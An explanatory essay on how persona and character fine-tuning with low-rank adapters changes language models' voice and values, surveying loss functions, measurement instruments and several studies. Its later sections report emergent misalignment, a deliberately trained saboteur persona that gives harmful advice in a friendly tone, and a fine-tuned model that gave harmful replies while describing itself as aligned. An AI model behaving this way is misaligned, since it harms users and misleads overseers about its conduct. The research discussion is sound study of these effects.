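# What small language models and low-rank adapters learn from persona data

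## Personas, adapters and the ways to measure a value

A language model learns to continue text, and a chatbot is a language model that developers have trained further to answer as one character, usually a polite and knowledgeable assistant. Developers can change that character by describing a new one in a prompt, which works only while the prompt is there, or by fine-tuning the model, which means continuing its training on text that shows the new character until the model answers that way unprompted. A persona is a consistent pattern of voice, traits and values that a model shows across many prompts, and persona data is training text that shows one. Fine-tuning that aims to change the assistant's default persona is called character training. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* defines it as work on "the personality, values, and/or manner" of a model's responses. The "and/or"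 is a difficulty because a model that has learned to talk like a cynic may or may not have learned to give cynical advice.

Much of the public evidence comes from mid-sized models, which have about 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Less of it comes from small models, which have up to about 4 billion.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to be nonchalant, meaning calm, simple in its advice and inclined to remind people that most things are no big deal. Partway through training, they asked the model for a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, covering its character, beliefs and values. The biography described a "low-key" assistant with eight guiding principles, including an easy-going nature. When they asked the trained model where to buy steroids, it declined, called steroids "pretty serious stuff"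 and recommended a "healthcare pro". The original Llama model also declines, with the sentence "I can't help with that."

So the voice changed but the decision stayed the same. The biography is harder to interpret because its prompt listed the traits the researchers wanted, and the text may be little more than a paraphrase of those instructions.

This example involves four things, each of which can change without the others. *Lexical markers* are the words, punctuation and tone by which a reader recognises the persona, such as "pro" for professional. *Trait expression* is the disposition a reader infers from whole replies, here a relaxed one; a reply can be relaxed in formal English or anxious and full of slang. *Stated values* are what the model says it values when asked directly, as in the biography. *Value-laden behaviour* is what the model advises, chooses or refuses when values are at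 stake but nobody asks about them, as in the steroids question.

Experiments with prompted personas show that some of these measures can disagree. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), most models scored well on keeping to a role's register but lower on answering from the role's particular perspective. *ActTraitBench* (2026) instructed 14 models to play people high or low on a personality trait, and in 12 of them the decisions were further from the target than the self-descriptions were. Neither result involves fine-tuning, so they show only that such disagreement is possible. People also show a gap between stated values and choices. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that scores on a value questionnaire had a correlation of 0.3 with choices in concrete scenarios for language models, and 0.4 for people.

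Casual impressions are a poor guide to whether a value has changed. *AI and My Values* (2026) asked people whether a model's answers sounded like them, and found in pilot testing that participants judged the position taken and the style of speech at the same time. An instrument for measuring a change in values needs to separate the two.

### Training on persona data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to predict example replies one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, training lowers the loss

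$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{1}{p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the token $w_i$ after reading all the tokens before it. The loss is small when the model finds each token of the example likely. Every token has the same weight in that average, and this matters for personas. A character's turns of phrase occur in nearly every reply, while the few tokens that turn a yes into a no occur only where the question calls for a decision. One would expect SFT on chatty data to teach the phrases readily, though nothing in the loss prevents the model from learning the decisions as well.

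Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of replies to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, and lowers

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to a change from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Maiya and colleagues obtained the preferred replies from a larger model with the persona's description in its prompt, and the rejected ones from the model they were about to train, without the description. If both replies refuse a request, they differ mostly in wording, and the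 model learns little from the pair about whether to refuse. If the persona would have decided differently, the model learns the decision too, so much of what it learns depends on which prompts are chosen.

The kind of text matters at least as much as the loss. The most obvious kind is dialogue in character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had one of Anthropic's Claude models play each of their historical figures and period types, and collected 300 questions and answers for each. Such dialogues convey much of a character's voice and professed beliefs, but they contain a decision only when a question requires one.

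Other researchers start from what real people wrote. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, used a collection with 50 forum posts from each of 8,675 people, labelled by Myers-Briggs type (a scheme that sorts people along four either-or dimensions). They added everyday dialogues that a classifier had labelled. The posts show how people of a given type write about whatever is on their minds, so they express values only incidentally. They also carry the habits of social media. In one generated dialogue, a speaker delivered sharp criticism and then signed off with "Love you lots!", which Krabbe and Shi take as a hint that the training data came from social media.

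Survey answers, by contrast, state values with almost no voice and contain no conduct. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with answers to the World Values Survey, which has polled people in more than 90 countries since 1981. They defined 63 personas by country, sex, age group and education, then fine-tuned on the five that the models matched worst, using fewer than 1,200 training pairs.

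Developers can also write a list of traits and generate replies to fit it. Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten first-person sentences for each persona, used them for the DPO stage, and then applied SFT to 12,000 further transcripts in which the model reflected on its own character or talked with a copy of itself. This material states the persona's values outright, which is convenient for training but makes the values harder to measure, since a model may later do well on a questionnaire by repeating descriptions of itself from its training text.

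The last kind of data shows conduct without stating the values behind it. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) paired ordinary questions, such as medical ones, with unsafe answers. The examples need not include anyone saying they are reckless, so if the trained model describes itself that way, it has gone beyond its examples.

### What a low-rank adapter changes

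Most of these experiments leave the original weights alone and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small addition to them. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which turns an input vector $x$ into an output vector $Wx$. LoRA replaces each chosen matrix by

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$W_0$ is the original, frozen matrix, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Training changes only $B$, which has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$, which has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. The constant $\alpha$ scales $BA$, and dividing it by $r$ keeps the best learning rate roughly the same across ranks, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*. $B$ usually starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so $BA$ is zero and the model's behavior is unchanged until training begins.

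An adapter has far fewer weights than the matrix it modifies. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. An adapter for it needs $r(d+k)$ weights, which is 64 × 8,192 = 524,288 at rank 64, or 3.1% of the original. At rank 1 it needs 8,192, or 0.05%. Maiya and colleagues and Sturgeon and colleagues both trained at rank 64 with $\alpha = 128$, so the scaling factor in front of $BA$ was 2. Krabbe and Shi used rank 16 and rank 32 on the attention matrices of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, which came to 0.13% and 0.27% of the model's parameters.

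An adapter that trains such a small percentage of a model's parameters does not necessarily have a small effect on its behaviour. Even at rank 1, the product $BA$ will in general alter all 16,777,216 entries of the matrix. The rank limits how varied those changes can be. A rank-1 adapter can add only multiples of one fixed vector to the matrix's output, with the multiple depending on the input, while a rank-64 adapter can combine 64 such vectors. If a disposition depends on a single direction inside the model, one vector might be enough to shift it.

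Thinking Machines trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and found that a rank-1 adapter did as well as training every weight. They attribute this to how little information the rewards carry, on the order of one bit per attempt. They estimate that one run supplied 320,000 bits in total, while a rank-1 adapter across the whole model has roughly 3 million trainable numbers. SFT on persona data supplies far more information per example, so the result does not carry over directly, and the effect of rank on a persona has to be tested by experiment.

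### Instruments

In *value surveys*, researchers ask a model the questions that pollsters ask people. One World Values Survey item, included in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), is "How important is religion in your life?", with four possible answers. Researchers ask each question repeatedly and compare the distribution of the model's answers with that of a human group. Czolgowski and Iyasele use the normalized Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group chose the first of four options and the model always chose the second, the distance would be one step out of a possible three, or 0.33. Other questionnaires are more direct, such as the one in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which names two conflicting values and asks in how many of 100 situations the model would "prioritize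 Value A over Value B". All of these methods record stated values, and whether a model's answers mean the same thing as a person's is a separate problem.

*Personality inventories* work similarly but cover traits. The Big Five Inventory-2, which *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) applies to language models, has 60 items on five broad domains and fifteen narrower facets. In a typical item, respondents rate how much they agree that they are someone who "is outgoing, sociable". The answer is a self-description and does not show whether the model's other replies are sociable.

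Researchers also use *trait judges*, which are usually other language models that read replies and score them. Sturgeon and colleagues asked their historical personas questions such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and a judge rated each answer from 0 (a generic assistant) to 100 (deeply in character). Judges can disagree. When a speaker in one of Krabbe and Shi's dialogues said that six months earlier nobody would have believed in compulsory masks, two judges took this as a sign of an abstract, intuitive mind and a third took it as a sign of attention to the present. On every dimension, agreement about the speakers' types was below the customary threshold for firm conclusions. *Persona Cartography* (2026), which trains a separate adapter to raise or lower each Big Five trait, calibrates its judge against a human-validated panel and adds multiple-choice tests.

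*Forced choices* require the model to pick between alternatives. In Maiya and colleagues' version, the prompt offers two adjectives, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answers an ordinary user request, and a judge infers the choice from the reply. From 25,000 of these choices, the researchers rated about 150 traits using the method that ranks chess players. They call the result a revealed preference, which is fair, but most of the adjectives describe styles of interaction, so the ratings measure trait expression more than values. The scenarios in *Knowing But Not Doing* are closer to value-laden behaviour because the model chooses between courses of action in matters such as careers, investments and relationships.

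*Style classifiers* sort replies by persona. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned a small text classifier to assign each reply, with its label hidden, to one of their eleven personas. For example, a refusal that teases the user about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger belongs under "sarcastic". A high score shows that the persona is recognisable, but not whether the classifier relied on vocabulary or something deeper. Plain counts are more transparent. *PersonaFactory* (2026) reports the share of replies from fine-tuned mid-sized models that contain headers, bullet points or emoji.

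Behaviour on ordinary questions has to be measured separately. Mukherjee and colleagues sample replies to questions unrelated to the persona and have a judge decide which replies exhibit it. The persona elicitation rate is the proportion that do. They compute it in-domain, on the kind of question used in training, and out-of-domain, on topics absent from the training data. For a model trained on unsafe medical advice, an out-of-domain question might be about home repairs.

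A few researchers examine the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing a reply, instead of its text. As Lambert describes it, they obtain a persona vector by prompting a model once to show a trait and once to suppress it, averaging the activations in each case and subtracting one average from the other. The resulting direction tracks how strongly later replies express the trait. Sturgeon and colleagues instead train a probe to separate true statements from false ones, and use it to test whether a model that speaks as Darwin also comes to represent Darwin's errors as true.

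### A test case and three views

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the share of misaligned answers to open-ended questions rose from zero to 10% in Qwen 3 8B, 12.6% in Qwen 2.5 14B and 6% in Llama 3.3 70B. Emergent misalignment is a useful test for theories of persona training because the examples show bad conduct in only one field, without a villain's voice to imitate.

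Stated values can also differ from behaviour in fine-tuned models. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B, a model well above mid-size, on six datasets. After training on bad security advice, the model gave at least one harmful reply in ten attempts on 97% of the test questions. Yet when it had to choose whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fit it better, it always picked the aligned one. After training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports, it nearly always picked the misaligned one.

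Researchers have three broad interpretations of results like these. The first is that fine-tuning on persona data teaches a manner of speaking and leaves the model's values roughly unchanged. The second is that it changes the whole character, so stated values and decisions change along with the voice, even on matters the data never covered. The third is that the model learned many characters in its original training, and fine-tuning selects one of them, along with that character's existing values.

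## The case that fine-tuning teaches only a manner of speaking

A model learns from an enormous body of text before it is fine-tuned on persona data, and a thousand or so lines of dialogue add little to that total. On the first of the three views, the model learns whatever recurs most often in those lines, which is the character's vocabulary, tone and conversational habits. A model fine-tuned on a cynic's forum posts would give its usual advice in a cynic's voice.

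### The superficial alignment hypothesis

This view comes from an older claim about how a language model becomes a chatbot. Developers first train a base model on large amounts of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it to answer users well, which researchers often call alignment. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining and that alignment teaches it only "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

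If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant. Zhou and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, far larger than the models in most persona experiments, on 1,000 prompts and replies. The prompts covered many topics, but the replies were all in the style of a helpful assistant. Human raters compared the resulting model, LIMA, with GPT-4, then the leading model, on 300 test prompts and judged LIMA's answers at least as good in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

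Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied the same question token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each of its tokens, given the same preceding text. With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of the tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. In one answer, the base model agreed on the key word, "Chihuahua", and on the dog's weight and length. The two models disagreed mostly on tokens like "Thank", "However" and "Remember". Two other pairs of 7B models, in which the tuned model had gone through only SFT, showed the same pattern.

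Lin and colleagues then tested base models without fine-tuning, giving them a system prompt and three example answers written in an assistant's style. On a test of 1,000 instructions, the results matched or beat those of some fine-tuned models, including Mistral 7B Instruct. If three examples in a prompt can produce a passable assistant, a model may not learn much from fine-tuning. By analogy, a persona would be one more format the model could already produce.

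The list of shifted tokens poses a problem for this argument, however. The tokens that Lin and colleagues class as stylistic or safety-related include "cannot", "sorry" and "Instead", which assistants use to refuse requests. If a base model would begin to explain where to buy steroids and the tuned model begins with "I cannot", the decision has changed completely, though the two models may differ on only a token or two. After those tokens they agree again, because a base model given a reply that begins "I cannot" will usually complete the refusal. This may partly explain why Lin and colleagues found the largest differences near the start of replies. The small number of tokens that alignment shifts therefore does not rule out a change of values, which may need to alter very little text.

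LIMA's handling of dangerous requests is also hard to classify. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples showed a full or partial refusal. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. The model may have learned what a refusal sounds like without learning to recognise harm. It is unclear how much of its caution came from those 13 examples, since the other 987 also taught it to sound like a responsible assistant.

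*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) questions whether the early experiments established the hypothesis, since they showed only that superficial methods can achieve some degree of alignment. It tries to find what proportion of the learned knowledge is superficial. It also notes that jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's training, easily undo alignment, as one would expect if the training had changed the model only superficially.

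*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that supporters of the hypothesis have made three different arguments. Some say that alignment needs few examples, others that few parameters have to change, and others that a good prompt is enough. "Knowledge" and "capabilities" also have no agreed definition, which critics have exploited. The paper offers a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

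All three arguments concern the size of a change, but in persona training even a small change can alter a model's values. For example, a model that followed the short instruction "Always side with the landlord" would change its advice to every tenant who asked.

### Why the loss favours style

The equal weight that SFT gives to every token offers this view a plausible mechanism, and an illustrative case with invented numbers shows how far it could go. A user asks whether to report a colleague who pads his expenses. The persona's reply is 100 tokens long and advises leaving the matter alone, where the untrained model would have advised reporting it. Suppose two tokens carry that judgement and the other 98 are grammar, ordinary content and the character's turns of phrase. Before training, the model gives each of the 98 a probability of 0.25 and each of the two a probability of 0.01. With natural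 logarithms, the average loss is

$$\frac{98\log 4 + 2\log 100}{100} = 1.45.$$

| Stage | Probability of each of the 98 tokens | Probability of each of the 2 tokens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
| Voice learned, judgement not | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Both learned | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Learning everything would lower the loss by 0.76. Learning the voice alone lowers it by 0.68, about 90% of that, but leaves the model no more likely to give the character's advice. A developer who watched only the loss would think training had gone well. When Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, they found that perplexity, the exponential of this average loss, did not correlate with the quality of the model's answers, so they chose by hand which version to keep, using 50 held-out prompts.

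But the same arithmetic also limits the argument. For a token with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log(1/p)$ with respect to the model's raw score for that token is $-(1-p)$, so the training signal is strongest for the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. At the start, the derivative has magnitude 0.99 for each of the two judgement tokens and 0.75 for each of the others. Once the model has learned the voice, the magnitude falls to 0.50 for the others but is still 0.99 for the judgement tokens, whose share of the loss has grown from 6% to 12%. This suggests that a model will learn the voice first and the judgement later, and a short training run could well end after the first but before the second.

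Whether the model learns the character's judgement also depends on how consistent the examples are. If the character opens every reply with "Well, now", every example pushes the model in the same direction. But the character's judgements differ from case to case. It may say "leave it" about the expenses and "report it" about a safety fault, and to get both right the model must either learn what connects them or memorise each answer separately.

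DPO may be more likely to teach only the voice. Once the model has raised the probability of the preferred reply far enough relative to the rejected one, the gradient shrinks for every token, including those that express the decision. If the two replies differ in both voice and decision, the model can reach that point by learning the voice alone, which leaves little gradient for learning the decision. A developer can prevent this by writing both replies in the same voice, so that they differ only in the decision.

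### Adapters trained on real people

The mechanism shows how a model could learn a person's voice without learning their judgements. Testing whether this happens requires persona data from people whose later words are available for comparison. For *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) collected 23,536 interviews with 1,000 public figures, including actors, musicians, athletes and scientists, and turned them into questions and answers. They chose 100 people with plenty of material and trained a separate low-rank adapter on Qwen3-8B for each, using about 1,375 question-and-answer pairs per person from the older interviews. They kept the most recent fifth of each person's interviews for testing.

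The researchers compared the adapters with the unmodified model, whose prompt contained either the person's name alone or 100 of the person's earlier answers. They also trained one shared adapter on data from all 1,000 people.

| Measure | Name only | 100 answers in prompt | One adapter per person | One shared adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality similarity | 74.8% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 61.4% |
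| Multiple-choice accuracy | 74.4% | 75.4% | 79.0% | 76.3% |
| Replies that contradict known facts | 14.7% | 13.8% | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| Similarity of content (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 2.73 | 2.44 | 2.33 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures "*how* a personality communicates but not *what* they know", and they attribute this to the limited capacity of an 8B model. This is about as close as any published result comes to saying that fine-tuning teaches only a manner of speaking, so both parts of it are worth checking.

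The first half depends on personality similarity. A judge model read all the answers from one source and rated the speaker low, neutral or high on each Big Five trait. Li and colleagues then compared these ratings with ratings of the person's real answers, subtracting ten percentage points for each step of difference on a trait. The adapters' gain of three points is therefore equivalent to one trait moving one step closer for three people in ten. The judge's ratings of a person's real earlier and later interviews agreed at 89.4%, so the adapters closed about a fifth of the gap between the unmodified model and that level.

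The gain is also close to the smallest difference detectable with 100 people. In separate comparisons with GPT-4.1, also on 100 people, a difference of 3.8 points in personality similarity was statistically significant, but no difference below three points was. And the score does not separate traits from habits of speech, since the judge's instructions list talkativeness, personal anecdotes and emoji as signs of extraversion.

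The second half of the claim, that the adapters do not capture what a person knows, conflicts with the multiple-choice results. To write the questions, Li and colleagues had a model reduce an interview answer to a single fact, for example whether a film director had tested two actors together before casting them. The wrong options were the opposite of the truth, a near miss and a plausible misconception. The questions test factual knowledge, and the individual adapters did best on them. A second score deducts a full point for choosing the opposite of the truth and half a point for any other error. The two scores together imply that the unmodified model chose the opposite on about 12% of questions and the adapters on just under 10%. Learning only a way of talking would not explain the adapters' better results.

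A better reading is that the adapters improved at recognising true statements about the person but got worse at producing them. Interview answers are full of names, places and numbers, and a model trained on them will probably add such details to its own answers. A wrong detail counts as a contradiction, while a vague reply counts as neutral. The table reports only contradictions, so it does not show whether correct details also became more common. The fall in content similarity suggests that much of the added detail was wrong or irrelevant.

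The shared adapter fits Li and colleagues' conclusion even less well. Its personality similarity fell 13 points below the unmodified model's, while its multiple-choice accuracy rose by two points. They think the data from 1,000 people interfered with one another in a single adapter. Whatever the cause, the adapter gained some facts and lost much of each person's manner, the opposite of what they concluded.

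*REALTALK* (Lee, Maharana and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from much less formal text. The researchers recruited ten Americans aged 18 to 25, each of whom exchanged messages with two partners for about three weeks. For each person, they fine-tuned a model on one of the two conversations and had it predict that person's next message in the other. They do not name the model, so its size is unknown.

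Other models then labelled the predicted and the real messages. After fine-tuning, the labels agreed more often on whether the message reflected on the speaker's own thoughts or feelings (77% of the time, up from 62%), whether it asked a clarifying or follow-up question (62%, up from 40%), and what its sentiment was (59%, up from 53%). Word overlap with the real message stayed at 0.14. Similarity of meaning rose from 0.76 to 0.78, which was not statistically significant. One speaker accounts for the whole rise, and for the other nine similarity stayed level or fell slightly.

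Lee and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning captures a speaker's style while leaving content largely unaffected. However, their content measure was unlikely to detect an effect on content, because a person's next message may depend on details that training on other conversations would not supply, such as what they had for lunch or a joke that only the two friends understand. Even a model that had learned all of the speaker's values would fail to predict such details.

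Their idea of style also covers more than vocabulary. Asking follow-up questions and talking about feelings are closer to traits than to word choices, and a habit of asking after other people may come from caring about them. The result therefore supports a weaker claim than the first view makes: fine-tuning on someone's messages changes how a model behaves in conversation, at least in the ways these labels cover.

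### Style taught on its own

Developers can also build training data in which only the style varies. Marquardt and Brule (2025) did this in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, using Llama 3.2 1B, the only small model among these experiments. They work at Restack, which sells software for deploying models, and wanted answers that sound natural when a voice assistant reads them aloud. A larger model wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia articles, then rephrased each answer in a conversational tone with the same content. For example, "The pool was shut down in 1967" became "Well, the pool closed down in 1967".

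They measured tone with the Flesch reading-ease score, which rises as sentences and words get shorter, and counted an answer as conversational at 60 or above. The original model reached that level on 23.1% of questions, even with a prompt that explained the score and asked for it. A rank-64 adapter trained on 9,000 examples raised this to 97.4%. With the best settings, 100 examples were enough for about 95%, but this depended heavily on the learning rate and the numerical precision of the original weights. At higher precision, 100 examples never raised the rate much above 50%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 96.2% with the same 100 examples and the best settings for small data, so the larger model had almost no advantage for this purpose.

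The content of the answers does not seem to have suffered. Their similarity in meaning to the expected answers rose from 0.79 to about 0.85, although part of that rise may reflect the tone that the expected answers shared. So a 1B model can learn a tone from very little text, as the loss argument predicts. But a readability formula is a narrow measure of tone, and the data could hardly have taught the model a value, because Marquardt and Brule drew the questions from encyclopaedia articles and kept the content of the answers fixed.

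*PersonaFactory* reports a similar separation of style and content at 8 billion parameters, with richer conversations. Its pipeline rewrote users' messages in the voices of synthetic personas without changing the requests, then generated new replies. A base model trained on these conversations adapted its style more closely to the user than one trained on the originals, and did about as well on capability benchmarks, except for one set of school mathematics problems. Style and content were harder to separate when only the users' messages changed, as a model trained on restyled messages with the original replies became worse at following instructions.

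### Knowing about a person and sharing their values

The main objection to this view is that it assumes a model learns facts and values in the same way. Most facts about a person are independent. Knowing where a musician grew up doesn't help predict who produced her second album, so an adapter has to store each fact separately, often after seeing it only once or twice. But a value such as putting family before career affects many of her answers, including what she says about touring, moving house and a film role she turned down. Across 1,375 answers, the value could recur dozens of times in different words. An adapter that is too small or too briefly trained to learn the facts might still learn the value, so a rise in factual contradictions is weak evidence that it failed to learn the value.

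The measures in these studies do little to show whether fine-tuning teaches more than a manner of speaking. Li and colleagues classified 27.7% of their interview questions as about motivations and values, which would be good material for a test. In their breakdown by subject for GPT-4.1, which worked from prompts alone, fewer than 3.5% of replies on motivations and values contradicted the record, against 16% to 23% on matters such as age, education and nationality. If the Qwen adapters followed the same pattern, most of their extra errors would concern biography. The low rate for motivations and values does not prove accuracy, because the judge was instructed to be lenient about opinions on the ground that people change their minds. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Marquardt and Brule measured values.

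In the steroids example from *Open Character Training*, a Llama 3.1 8B model fine-tuned on a nonchalant persona changed its voice but still refused to help someone buy steroids. This doesn't show that the model learned only the voice, because a nonchalant person has no particular reason to help and would have refused too. A fair test needs a character who would decide differently from the original assistant, and questions whose answers do not appear in the training data.

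Emergent misalignment comes close to such a test, since it appeared in Qwen 3 8B without a distinctive voice to copy, and it is evidence against the view that fine-tuning teaches only a manner of speaking. The view is more plausible when the data contains no decisions, or only decisions the assistant would have made anyway. Training data for customer-service tones and light-hearted personalities is often like this, and it gives the model little to learn besides a voice.

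## The case that fine-tuning changes the whole character

On the second view, fine-tuning a model on a few traits also changes related ones, and the model's decisions change along with its voice. People's traits tend to change together in a similar way. Someone who becomes kinder will usually listen more, judge less and give different advice, without being taught each separately. Some developers of commercial assistants hope for something like this. Anthropic first used character training on Claude 3, to give it traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, and suggested that this training might make models more discerning about which harmful requests to decline.

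Anthropic has not disclosed its full method, so the most detailed public evidence comes from *Open Character Training*, in which Maiya and colleagues trained three models to adopt 11 personas each. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B are mid-sized, and Google's Gemma 3 4B is small. Most personas are temperaments or ways of talking, such as sarcastic, remorseful, impulsive and poetic. Three have more to do with values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" persona cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" persona is a saboteur that gives harmful advice in a friendly tone.

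### From a list of traits to a trained model

The researchers call each persona's list of first-person sentences a constitution. The humorous persona's list includes being comfortable joking about its own imperfections, and the misaligned persona's includes taking quiet pleasure in causing harm. They revised the lists after seeing how early versions of the trained models behaved.

Maiya and colleagues wrote five user messages to bring out each trait on a persona's list, and a larger Llama model wrote 45 similar ones, which gave roughly 500 messages per persona. They added the prompts from Zhou and colleagues' LIMA experiment. For DPO, the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the preferred replies under instructions to show the traits without mentioning them. The student, the model being trained, wrote the rejected replies. This stage, which they call distillation, used about 6 million tokens of text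 per persona, and that text did not include the list of traits.

In the next stage, introspection, the student wrote its own training data. With the list now in its prompt, it answered ten questions about itself 1,000 times each. One asked it to write a letter to an earlier version of itself, and another asked about its primary drives. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. In half of these the copies could talk about anything, and in the other half the prompt invited them to reflect on themselves. The researchers removed the list from these 12,000 transcripts and trained the student on them with SFT. They hoped a model describing its own character would fill in details the list had left out. Each stage trained a rank-64 adapter, and the researchers merged the two at the end.

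In one example, introspection changed what a model wrote about as well as its tone. When Maiya and colleagues asked the original Llama model for a haiku, it wrote about snow and moonlight, themes it returned to almost every time. The humorous model still wrote about snowflakes after distillation, but after introspection it compared its thoughts to popcorn. Maiya and colleagues present the poem as an anecdote.

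### Choosing between two traits

The researchers used the forced-choice test, in which the model silently adopts one of two traits, to find out how far a persona had spread beyond its list. The 144 trait words make 10,296 possible pairs, so 25,000 judgements cover each pair between two and three times on average and each word about 350 times.

They turned the choices into Elo scores, as in chess. If trait $A$ has score $R_A$ and trait $B$ has score $R_B$, the expected chance that the model picks $A$ is

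$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

After each choice, the score of $A$ changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 if the model picked $A$ and 0 otherwise, and $K$ sets the step size. Suppose "gentle" has a score of 1,200, "blunt" has 1,000, and $K$ is 32. The formula gives "gentle" a 76% chance of being picked, so its $E_A$ is 0.76. If the model picks "gentle", it gains 32 × 0.24 = 7.7 points and "blunt" loses the same number. If the model picks "blunt", then "blunt" gains 24.3 points and "gentle" loses 24.3, a larger change because the result was less expected.

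The trained Llama models' scores moved in sensible directions. The flourishing and loving personas both scored lower on traits like arrogance and higher on kinder ones. The flourishing persona became more ethical and less sycophantic, while the loving persona became gentler and more contemplative. The misaligned persona became more argumentative and less remorseful. Since the lists describe only how the persona should behave, Maiya and colleagues take the fall in opposing traits as a sign that the model had learned the broader character the list implies as well as the behaviour it describes.

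This inference has two problems. First, every point that one trait gains in an Elo system comes from another, so some traits had to fall whatever the model had learned. The evidence is in which ones fell. A model that had only learned to pick "gentle" whenever it saw the word would have taken points from the other 143 words more or less evenly, not from arrogance in particular. Second, the lists do mention some opposites. The loving list, for example, includes "avoiding harshness or judgment". Still, that list covers only a few of the 144 words, and an orderly shift across the rest suggests that the model learned a connected set of traits.

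Comparing the three models, each from a different company, gives stronger evidence. Before training, Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma excitable and even anxious. The researchers ranked all the traits for each model and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average over the three pairs of models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving persona, even though the ten sentences describing that persona did not mention most of the traits.

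However, the three models shared a teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which wrote the preferred replies for all of them and also judged which traits they had chosen. The models may have converged on GLM's version of a loving assistant, including habits that have little to do with love. That change would still go well beyond the list, but it would come from the thousands of example replies.

### Attempts to break the role

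If fine-tuning has changed the model's default character rather than taught it a role, telling it to stop acting should have little effect, because it has no other character to return to. Maiya and colleagues tested this by adding instructions to 500 new prompts. In some, they told the model to ignore any role-play and respond in a way that felt true to its real identity. In others, they told it to answer in a neutral tone. They then ran the style classifier on the replies.

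The researchers compared fine-tuning a persona with putting the trait list in the prompt and with activation steering, which adds a direction similar to a persona vector to the model's activations while it writes. Prompted personas often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Steered personas held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuned personas were the easiest to recognise on average, and more so after introspection than after distillation alone.

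In another test, the original model answered the user's first message in its normal voice. The fine-tuned model then took over and responded to "Tell me more." A model that continues text is likely to keep the voice already there. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine how many of a persona's replies the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that persona. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing among 11 personas would score about 0.09.

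| Model | After distillation | After distillation and introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The small model did as well as the larger Llama, so a persona can withstand this kind of pressure at 4 billion parameters. Qwen had the lowest scores at both stages. Lambert (2025), who co-authored the work, writes in *Opening the black box of character training* that character is generally easy to imprint, but that models like Qwen have more rigid personalities that are harder to edit out.

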